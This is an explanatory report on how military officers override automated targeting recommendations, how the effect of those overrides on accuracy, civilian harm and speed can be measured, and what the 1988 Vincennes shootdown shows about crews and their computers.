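# Human override of automated decision support in military targeting and its effect on system performance

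## What commanders can change in a machine's targeting recommendation

A military decision-support system is software that sorts information and recommends targets, weapons, timings or plans, but leaves the decision to a person. An override is a person's decision to reject or alter one of its recommendations. Armed forces rarely publish how often officers override the software. The effect of overrides on results is even harder to establish, because nobody sees what would have happened if the officer had accepted the recommendation.

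Militaries have used decision support software for decades, for instance to help air defence crews pick out objects in the sky, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024). Older systems follow fixed rules, so one that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always returns the same range for the same figures. Newer systems learn patterns from large sets of examples. They label an object a missile because it resembles things that people labelled "missile" in the training data, so the answer is probabilistic and its assumptions are hard to inspect.

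### From detection to damage assessment

Targeting means choosing what to attack and matching a weapon or other means to it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into two kinds. In deliberate targeting, staff have time to put the target into a plan, usually an air tasking order, the daily document that assigns aircraft to targets and times. Preparing one order takes 72 to 96 hours and carrying it out takes about 24, so a headquarters usually has five orders at different stages. Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up too late for the plan. The steps are essentially the same, but staff may have to finish them in minutes. American officers name the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and call the sequence the kill chain.

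In a hypothetical case, a drone films a truck beside an orchard, and software scanning the video flags it as a rocket launcher. Commanders have already shaped this find step by deciding where the drone would look and which kinds of target mattered most. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff's *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* describes how such a detector works. A neural network processes the picture and gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. Here the scores might be 0.87 for launcher, 0.09 for ordinary truck and 0.04 for something else. The 0.87 is reliable only to the extent that the new picture resembles the training pictures. A network that learned from vehicles standing in the open in summer will probably make mistakes over half-hidden vehicles in winter. An analyst who thinks the truck is carrying drainpipes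 can drop it as a possible target at this step, or keep the drone on it until the picture improves.

In the fix step, staff turn more sensors on the truck to confirm its identity and exact location, and they estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. Software combines the sensor reports to calculate precise coordinates. The target is easiest to change at this step. For example, if a second drone shows that the truck is a decoy and the real launcher is under trees 50 metres away, the analyst moves the aimpoint. In the track step, sensors keep the launcher in view. If they lose it, staff must repeat the fix step.

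The step that officers call "target" is often the longest. They check the launcher against the no-strike list (hospitals, churches and other protected places) and the restricted list, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and get approval. Software does much of the arithmetic. One program estimates how well a weapon would work against a target, and another estimates collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to people and property nearby. People still do some of the calculations, though, and the course materials that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) list for collateral damage analysts include casualty and aimpoint worksheets as well as the software. Artillery units have a system that checks whether a fire mission would break the boundaries that protect friendly troops. Leaders typically confirm its answer with colleagues anyway, and Lowrance et al. suspect that they doubt the system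 has the latest information.

Suppose the software recommends striking a launcher beside a farmhouse in eight minutes, using a guided bomb from an aircraft overhead, and estimates three civilian casualties at the house. The officer can approve the strike, refuse it, choose a smaller bomb, or wait for the launcher to move away from the house. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the most recent public edition of American joint targeting doctrine, does not allow the decision to rest on a "mechanistic or numeric process" alone. It also gives a commander reviewing a whole list of proposed targets three options: approve, not approve, or approve with modifications.

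The officer on duty applies the rules of engagement, the orders that set when, against whom and under what conditions force may be used, but cannot change them. The president, the secretary of defense and senior commanders set the rules for a particular operation, and may reserve certain targets for their own approval or forbid certain weapons. The rules can be stricter than the law of war but never looser. If the officer reports that launchers keep appearing beside farmhouses, a commander with the authority might require approval from headquarters for any strike within 200 metres of a home. That would change how this launcher and every later one are handled.

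In the engage step, the pilot receives the order to strike. Checks on the target's identity continue throughout the engagement, so a pilot who sees children climbing on the target truck can still decide not to release the bomb. In the final step, assessment, analysts compare new imagery with the intended damage and may recommend a second attack. They assess only targets that were struck, so they have no strike damage to examine when an officer wrongly refuses to strike a launcher.

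### Four kinds of intervention

The people in this story intervened in four ways, which discussions of "human control" tend to lump together.

An advance constraint is a limit or setting that people fix before the system makes recommendations. Examples are a confidence threshold and, for later launchers, the commander's 200-metre rule. Lowrance and colleagues propose a controller, which is not in service. It would use the detector's confidence, the commander's tolerance for risk and the danger to civilians and friendly troops to determine which steps can run automatically and which must wait for a person. A commander who accepted more risk would let more detections skip the analysts' queue, though a human would still authorise every strike. American forces did use one such constraint, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which was a number for expected civilian casualties. According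 to Defense Daily, it came into wider use in the campaign in Iraq and Syria under President Obama, and the Pentagon removed it from its doctrine in 2018.

A commander can accept a recommendation, reject it, or edit it by changing the aimpoint, bomb, time or aircraft. Even after a recommendation is accepted, the action can be stopped while it is under way, as when the pilot does not release the bomb.

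Overrides include edits, rejections, and halts that withdraw a strike the software recommended. A constraint set in advance is not an override, because the software has not yet made a recommendation. Counting only rejections therefore misses most of what people did. The figures below are invented and describe a week in which the software makes 1,000 detections of possible launchers.

| What people did | Effect | Does a count of rejections include it? |
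|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold that hides detections scoring under 0.8 | 600 of 1,000 never reach an officer | No |
| Set a civilian casualty limit | 100 more drop out, leaving 300 recommendations | No |
| Changed the time, weapon or aimpoint | 60 of the 300 | No |
| Rejected the recommendation | 15 of the 300 | Yes |
| Called off the strike after approving it unchanged | 6 of the 300 | No |

Officers rejected 15 of the 300 recommendations, a rejection rate of 5 per cent, so a newspaper could reasonably report that they approve 95 per cent. The override rate, which also counts recommendations that people altered, is 81 out of 300, or 27 per cent. Neither rate includes the 700 detections that the settings removed. Of the original 1,000 detections, 219 ended in a strike that nobody had changed.

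Setting the threshold lets a commander influence the recommendations, but this is weaker control than examining each case. Whoever set the threshold excluded 600 cases without looking at any of them, and some may have been real launchers. A setting can also loosen control, as when lowering the threshold to 0.6 lets more doubtful trucks through. Outsiders have particular trouble assessing this control because they often cannot see the settings. The standing American rules of engagement, for example, are in a classified instruction. A low rejection rate alone could reflect good software, strict settings or an officer who has stopped reading the recommendations.

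### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The officer who approves the strike on the drainpipe truck because the screen reads 0.87 shows the first form. The second is easier to overlook because, if the software misses a launcher, there is no recommendation to reject, and an analyst who relies on alerts never looks at that orchard. The only remedy Lowrance and colleagues see for missed targets is for analysts to spot-check the raw imagery without prompting from the software.

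The International Committee of the Red Cross, in comments published with its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, warns that people over-trust a machine's output, especially when it matches what they already expected. It also describes a "rubber stamp" trap. When software merges identification, weapon choice and damage estimate into one proposal, the person who once had a say at each step can decide only whether to trust the system, and that decision becomes harder as the software merges more steps.

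Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. An officer who saw the software mistake a tractor for a launcher last week may reject a correct warning today, and the launcher fires. Telling either mistake from good judgement requires knowing whether the target was really a launcher. Even if the software was right about that, the officer may have been right to reject the strike because the bomb would have killed too many people in a nearby farmhouse.

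### Waiting for approval, or acting unless stopped

How much a commander's ability to change a recommendation matters depends on what the system does when the human does nothing. Some systems wait for approval, while others act unless somebody stops them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) sets out the US terms, which are officially based on the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop". A weapon with a human "on the loop" can engage by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. Once activated, a weapon with the human "out of the loop" selects and engages targets without further intervention. People routinely mix up the official categories, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

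If the officer's radio fails in the orchard example, or forty other alerts arrive in the same minute, an approval-first system spares the suspected launcher, while a system that acts unless stopped destroys it. Both outcomes occur whether or not the target really is a launcher. An overloaded officer therefore lets targets escape under the first design and lets mistaken strikes proceed under the second. Approval statistics also differ in meaning, because an approval in the first design records a person's decision, while in the second it may record only that nobody objected.

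In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that it has not released. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes humans as initiating actions in current practice and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". Commanders would remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tool they used. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the 2023 directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* by the think tank CSIS.

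### What counts as performance

Whether an override improved performance depends on which of five measures is used. Speed is the time from detection to strike. Correct identification means neither mistaking a harmless truck for a launcher nor missing a real launcher. The number of targets destroyed is the measure commanders have traditionally cared about, though destroying many unimportant ones may do little for the campaign. Own losses include those inflicted by the enemy and those from fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Civilian harm is the hardest of the five to count from the air.

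An override can improve some of these measures and worsen others. Suppose the software recommends striking the launcher at once, but the officer sees farm workers loading a trailer beside it and holds the aircraft back for 25 minutes. Before the workers drive away unhurt, the launcher fires a salvo that kills two of the officer's own soldiers. The aircraft then destroys the launcher. The override delayed the strike and led to the two soldiers' deaths, but it spared the workers and did not change the number of targets destroyed.

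Delay is not always harmful. The ICRC points out that armies already recognise "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. The U.S. Air Force warns that haste can lead to a badly set fuse, a poor direction of attack or an unsuitable bomb, any of which may spare the launcher or hit somebody else. The same 25 minutes might therefore have allowed a more precise strike or given the launcher time to drive away. A researcher would rate the officer's decision a failure if they measured only the time to strike, but a success if they counted only civilian deaths.

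## How the effect of a human change is measured

The simplest case to measure is a yes-or-no recommendation. The software labels a vehicle a launcher or a harmless truck, and the officer keeps the label or overrides it. An override corrects an error if the label was wrong and creates one if it was right. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on the override rate and on override precision, which is the share of overrides in which the software was wrong.

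Write r for the override rate and p for override precision. Officers correct a share r × p of all recommendations and spoil a share r × (1 − p), so:

change in accuracy = r × p − r × (1 − p) = r × (2p − 1)

Suppose the machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and officers reverse 100 of its answers. The machine-alone baseline, the accuracy without intervention, is 90 per cent. If the reversals corrected 60 machine errors and made 40 correct answers wrong, accuracy rises to 92 per cent. If they corrected only 20 errors, accuracy falls to 84 per cent. The break-even precision, the share of reversals that must correct errors for accuracy to stay the same, is 50 per cent.

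The machine's accuracy limits how high p can go, although it does not appear in the formula. An officer who reversed 100 of these recommendations at random would catch about ten errors and lower accuracy to 82 per cent. If the machine were right in 990 cases, an officer who reversed 100 answers would lower accuracy even if those included all ten errors, because the other 90 were right. The formula does not cover edits, such as the changes operators make to automated vehicle plans in laboratory experiments. A moved aimpoint, for example, can be wrong even when the original was wrong too.

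### Wrong strikes, lost targets and delay

Accuracy counts a bombed farm truck and an escaped launcher as one error each, although few commanders would call them equally bad. Let C_w be the cost of a wrong strike and C_r the cost of losing a valid target. Cancelling a recommended strike saves C_w if the machine was wrong and costs C_r if it was right. On average a cancellation gains p × C_w − (1 − p) × C_r, which is positive when:

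p > C_r / (C_w + C_r)

If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a lost target, the break-even precision is 10 per cent, meaning that cancelling strikes reduces total harm if more than 10 per cent of the cancellations correct machine errors. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 strikes and officers cancel 100, of which 20 were machine errors. Accuracy falls from 90 to 84 per cent, but the officers prevent 20 × 9 = 180 units of harm and cause 80 by losing valid targets, a net gain of 100. Ordering strikes that the software advised against reduces total harm only if the machine is wrong in more than 90 per cent of such cases.

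Data cannot show whether nine is the right ratio. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the two kinds of error may harm different people. In lending, a bad loan hurts the bank and a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant. In targeting, civilians suffer most from a wrong strike, and soldiers within the launcher's range suffer from a wrongful refusal to strike. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, partly address this problem with a test that gives the range of ratios over which people outperform software, so readers can apply their own ratio.

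Review also takes time, during which targets can escape. If targets can be hit for 30 minutes on average, and those remaining are equally likely to escape in any minute, the share left after t minutes is e^(−t/30). A 10-minute review leaves about 72 per cent of all targets under review, including those the officer approves. In the example above, about 232 of the 820 valid targets that officers approved would escape during a 10-minute review, turning the net gain of 100 into a net loss of 132. A two-minute review would lose only about 53, leaving a net gain of 47.

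These figures assume that the wrongly identified vehicles stay put and that escaped launchers never reappear. They also depend on the exponential curve. If every launcher needed at least 15 minutes to pack up, none would escape during a 10-minute review that began as soon as it parked.

### Better judgement or more caution

If officers with new software bomb fewer harmless trucks, they may have become better at telling trucks from launchers or may simply be refusing more strikes. Signal detection theory provides a way to measure these two effects separately.

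Signal detection theory, which *Beyond detection rate* introduces in plain terms, places every case on a single scale by the strength of the evidence that the target is a launcher. Launchers tend to score higher than trucks, but the two groups overlap. The officer approves a strike when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Approving a launcher is a hit and refusing one is a miss. Approving a truck is a false alarm and refusing one is a correct rejection. Raising the criterion reduces false alarms but increases misses. The officer can reduce both only by getting better at telling launchers from trucks.

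Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of launchers that the officer approves for attack, and F is the share of trucks that the officer approves for attack. Z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. A higher d′ means the officer is better at telling launchers from trucks, and a higher c means the officer is more cautious about approving attacks. The table uses invented figures for an officer who sees 100 launchers and 100 trucks.

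| Officer | Launchers struck | Trucks struck | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| More cautious | 69 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Better at telling them apart | 93 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The more cautious officer and the more discerning one each bomb nine fewer trucks. But the cautious officer also hits 15 fewer launchers, while the discerning one hits nine more launchers. Someone who counted only bombed trucks would rate the two officers the same.

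How cautious a person working with an automated weapon system should be depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common real targets are, according to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). If trucks and launchers are equally common, and striking a truck is nine times as bad as missing a launcher, an officer should approve a strike only if the evidence is at least nine times as likely to come from a launcher as from a truck. If there are nine trucks for every launcher, the evidence has to be at least 81 times as likely.

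The machine's answer is evidence. An officer should therefore need less support from the picture to approve after an alert, and more without one, according to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023). This shift is automation bias only if it is larger than the software's record justifies.

Benk and Miller's own experiment shows why accuracy alone can mislead. They asked 290 people in Britain whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations that were right 70 per cent of the time. The recommendations lowered people's thresholds by between 0.19 and 0.34 on the c scale, but had no significant effect on d′ or overall accuracy. People with more knowledge of the task discriminated better, but their thresholds were no different. A further group, who had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation,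 kept thresholds close to those of people working alone. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 for people with a plain recommendation. Word puzzles are very different from targeting, but if officers' thresholds shifted in the same way, they would strike more trucks and miss fewer launchers, and their accuracy score might not change.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to the advice itself, with correct advice as the signal. A person's ability to spot wrong advice is separate from their inclination to accept or reject advice of any quality. Accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate. An order to "trust the system more" changes the inclination to accept advice without making anyone better at finding the system's mistakes.

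### The rejected target

All these calculations require knowing whether the machine was wrong. Damage assessment covers only struck targets, so usually nobody learns whether a human was right to reject the machine's recommendation.

Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. D'Amour encountered it while advising a company that made small loans. The company could use repayment records to check a loan officer's decision to approve a loan that the software would have refused, but it had no such records when the officer refused a loan that the software would have approved. The same gap arises when a military officer cancels a recommended strike, because no one sees what the strike would have done.

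Missing outcomes can make it impossible to tell whether overrides helped or hurt. If officers cancel 100 of 1,000 recommended strikes and nobody learns what any of the targets were, override precision could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and the effect on accuracy could be anywhere from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 10. If continued drone surveillance shows that 24 of the cancelled targets were harmless and 16 were real launchers, the other 60 remain unknown, and the effect still lies between a loss of 5.2 points and a gain of 6.8. Analysts cannot assume that the 60 resemble the 40, because a vehicle that stays in view for hours may differ from one that drives off under trees.

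The problem is worse when the person deciding has information that nobody recorded, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. An officer might refuse a strike after a phone call about a wedding nearby. An analyst who later compared that refusal with approved strikes that looked the same in the database would be comparing unlike cases.

Researchers have made the most progress in courts, where judges decide whether to release people before trial. Software predicts who will miss a court date or commit a crime if released, but a person in jail cannot do either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

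Under simple best-case and worst-case assumptions about how the jailed defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. However, the court assigned cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of defendants whom lenient judges had released to estimate how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that strictness alone would not make a judge look better.

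On that comparison, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by making good use of facts it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so counting overrides would not have shown which judges did better.

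Ben-Michael and colleagues got a different result in Dane County, Wisconsin, where they randomised whether the judge saw the software's recommendation in each of 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the software's in about 30 per cent of cases when the recommendation was hidden and about 25 per cent when it was visible. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, but the software alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Although this analysis used interim data, the two studies together rule out a general conclusion about overrides, because results depend on the particular software and people.

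The Wisconsin design would suit targeting because a human makes every decision. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 suspected launchers and randomly chooses 500 for which officers see the software's advice. With the advice, officers order 300 strikes, of which 30 are wrong, so they hit 270 real launchers. Without it, they order 260 strikes, of which 40 are wrong, so they hit 220. Because random assignment gives the two groups about the same number of real launchers, officers with the advice also fail to strike about 50 fewer of them. This difference can be estimated without inspecting the rejected targets.

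This method measures the effect of the advice on the officers. Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate only upper and lower limits for a comparison with the machine alone, because the machine would have struck some targets that officers in both groups refused. The method also assumes that one decision does not affect the outcome of another. That may be false in war, where destroying one launcher can prompt the crews of others to move.

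Other workarounds need stronger assumptions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies that compared strict and lenient decision-makers, and others that treated a case as truly negative if several people consistently rejected it. The second approach would be dangerous in targeting, because officers who had learned from the same manual might all reject the same well-disguised launcher.

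### Experiments and combat records

A trial avoids the problem of missing outcomes because the researchers know the right answers in advance. The most informative design tests the machine alone, people alone and both together on the same cases. The effect of the human changes is the combined score minus the machine's score alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which the AI scored 73 per cent, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, a loss of four points compared with the AI alone. When the researchers who ran it tested bird identification, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the combination 90, a gain of 17 points over the AI alone.

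Researchers cannot tell from totals like these how people went wrong. A four-point loss could come from overriding 20 per cent of answers with 40 per cent precision, or 5 per cent of answers with 10 per cent precision. To find out, researchers have to record each person's answer before and after the advice, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin did with West Point cadets in a target-identification task (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

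Researchers can also plant false recommendations among true ones to see who catches them. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searched for rare cancers with computer prompts that were correct, wrong or absent. They discriminated best with correct prompts and worst with wrong ones. Planting errors allows researchers to calculate override precision exactly, but the result holds only for the error rate they chose. Suppose an officer catches 60 per cent of the machine's errors and wrongly reverses 5 per cent of its correct answers. If 20 per cent of the advice is wrong in the laboratory, override precision is 75 per cent and accuracy rises by 8 points. If only 2 per cent is wrong in service, the same officer's precision drops to about 20 per cent and accuracy falls by 3.7 points.

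Replay means running the software again on recorded data. It takes few resources and, where the correct answer is known, provides a baseline for the machine's performance alone. As D'Amour observes, nobody can replay the person, because an officer who decided a case with advice cannot go back and decide it without that advice. Replay also stops working once the machine's choice differs from what happened. A recording of an aircraft destroying a launcher at noon cannot show what the launcher would have done at one o'clock if it had survived.

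A decision log from real operations gives the override rate and review time directly. A good log records what the software recommended, what the officer changed, why, and how long it took. Checking it against damage assessments adds the results of approved strikes. *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, by the research organisation CNA, shows the kind of result such a check can produce. It used public data to estimate that about 8 per cent of American strikes there since 2011 appeared to cause civilian casualties, and it called for a regular assessment process. This error rate covers approved strikes and excludes those that people refused.

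Damage assessment is also an imperfect measure of whether a targeting decision was right. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the general problem of judging decisions by a measurable proxy for what matters. Imagery can show that a building collapsed without showing who was inside, so a log may record a strike on the wrong people as a success.

Another approach compares planned missions with those that crews flew. If the air tasking order sent 100 aircraft to named targets and 30 attacked something else, 30 missions changed. Cloud, engine trouble and a shortage of tanker aircraft all produce changes that look like overrides in the totals. The original plan may also have come from human planners, in which case nobody overrode a machine. The comparison shows how much changed, but measuring the effect on results also requires an estimate of what the original missions would have achieved.

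When commanders change the rules, researchers can compare results before and after. In May 2013 President Obama announced that the United States would authorise drone strikes outside declared war zones only with "near certainty" that no civilians would be harmed. This rule was set in advance and involved no software recommendation, but it illustrates the method with real strikes. Bennett-Jones, using figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted 371 strikes in Pakistan before the speech, which killed between 416 and 953 civilians. The 42 strikes afterwards killed between 0 and 6 civilians. Civilian deaths per strike fell from between 1.1 and 2.6 to at most 0.14.

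*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) estimated that the policy averted 320 civilian casualties, using a regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump in results at a cutoff. The method assumes that nothing else relevant changed abruptly at the same point, but even the date of the policy is uncertain. Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes* says it was introduced between 2011 and 2013. The United States was also buying better drones and employing more analysts at the time, according to War on the Rocks. The fall in deaths per strike is large and the policy probably contributed to it, but the figure of 320 is much less certain. The figure also doesn't account for how many valid targets went unstruck because of the policy, so it cannot separate better identification from greater caution.

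### Average results from human–AI experiments

The largest collection of trials is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new experiments appear. Its October 2026 run combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.53, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, could also be compared with the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

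Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, found the same pattern and helps to explain it. A human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. The combination of human and AI beat both by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. This explanation fits the results for the birds and the hotel reviews, but their data do not prove it.

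Military systems differ from the systems and conditions in these experiments. The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI, which leaves out simple classifiers and rule-based aids, and so many of the detectors and calculators used in targeting. The 2024 analysis is closer to military systems in this respect. In both, results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular system. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* adds that many laboratory studies use simulated AI, low stakes and tasks that need little expertise. Participants in these studies also do not face an enemy who uses decoys to mislead them.

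Matching faces resembles identifying targets more than most laboratory tasks do. In the earlier face-matching studies that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews, people with AI help never surpassed the AI's own accuracy. In medicine, where mistakes can also kill, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians working with language models did not always outperform the models alone.

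Feedback may matter as much as the stakes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 analysis, argues that researchers should test whether people learn when to rely on AI. An experimenter can tell participants after each answer whether they were right, but an officer who rejects a target rarely finds out and may repeat the same mistake for years.

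A lower accuracy score would not by itself show that officers should stop cancelling strikes. If a wrongful strike is counted as nine times as bad as a wrongful cancellation, cancellations that are right only one time in five still do more good than harm, provided the review is quick. The finding most likely to apply to targeting is that the value of human changes depends on whether the person or the software is better at the particular task. An army could test that before deploying a system by giving officers and software the same recorded cases separately. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they treat this as a lead for further experiments. In targeting, software might search the video while an officer checks for things the software cannot see, such as the phone call about the wedding.

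## Air defence crews and their computers: the Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Two American air defence disasters left unusually good records of what the computer got right or wrong and how the crew responded. In 1988 the computer on the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly recorded an airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards them, and the captain shot down the airliner. In 2003 the software of the US Army's Patriot missile system twice reported an enemy missile that was not there. The crews did not stop the system from firing, and it destroyed two friendly aircraft.

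### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers. Aegis follows many aircraft at once and gives each a track number, which ships share over a radio data link so that they can all refer to the same aircraft. The crew worked at consoles in the combat information centre, where four large screens showed each aircraft's position and speed but could not show its current altitude. An operator had to select the aircraft and read its altitude off a small display on the console.

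On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Airliners and military aircraft shared the airport, and Iran had moved F-14 fighters there about a week before. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) uses the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what followed. The tapes recorded both the aircraft's movements and the buttons operators pressed.

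| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded about the airliner | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
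| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began, late in this minute, to report falling altitude |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | Turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | First missile hit |

All 290 people on board Flight 655 died. A standing order applied the "assumed enemy" label to every track originating in Iran. This was an advance constraint, so the screens showed the flight as a suspected enemy before anyone on the ship had assessed it. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, later ordered a correction.

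The F-14 report came from a transponder reading. A ship can send out a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Flight 655 replied only in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use, but the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed the query at the airport as the airliner took off, and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The investigators thought that a military aircraft on the ground had probably replied, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The main Aegis computer never attached a Mode II code to the airliner, but another operator typed "F-14" next to its track on the large screen, which then showed a mistaken human judgement alongside accurate radar measurements.

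Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. When one officer said it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. Then a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, began calling out that the aircraft was losing height. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on without looking at the altitude on the console in front of him. Rogers fired 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

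### Where the false descent came from

The investigators never settled why the petty officer reported a descent. He may have called out only the range, which was falling as the airliner approached, and his listeners may have taken "eleven, ten, nine" for thousands of feet. Or he may have misread the range as the altitude. Three other crew members supported his account, but perhaps only because they had heard him.

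Several witnesses remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude as it fell toward the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. So at least one witness had probably remembered a real reading from the wrong moment.

Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as a psychological explanation. Once the petty officer was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. The experts did not interview anyone under the conditions of that morning, and their explanation would fit almost any misreading by a frightened operator.

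Captain Rogers blamed a mix-up over track numbers. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had labelled the same aircraft 4131, and within about a minute the computers dropped 4474 as a duplicate and kept 4131. Some three minutes later a British destroyer's data link used 4474 for a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who still typed in 4474 for the airliner would have seen the other aircraft's speed and altitude.

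The tapes show that one operator selected 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the shot. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The ship's report after the shooting gave the supposed F-14's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner was flying at about 380. The similar speeds hint at a mix-up, but there is no evidence that the operator passed the reading to anyone. The investigators rejected a track mix-up because the data link had never carried two aircraft under the number 4131 at once. That rules out one kind of computer error, but a person could still have used the old number.

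In her Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared the tapes with the witnesses' recollections and agreed with Rogers. She concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than the Navy thought. But her statistics depend on witnesses' memories of a traumatic event, and her interviews were with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in her conclusions.

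### Whether the captain overrode Aegis

Aegis made no recommendation about Flight 655, so the captain had nothing to override. It measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude, and the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Aegis also fired only after approval. One operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times, to no effect, because a senior operator had not finished authorising the engagement. The senior operator kept pressing "engage" when he needed to choose a weapon.

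The shooting therefore cannot be counted in an override rate, and it does not fit the standard labels for misplaced trust either. The crew relied too much on one electronic reading, the Mode II code, and did not look at another, the altitude, though nobody seems to have distrusted the altitude display. The air defence adviser told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with those people before and found them reliable.

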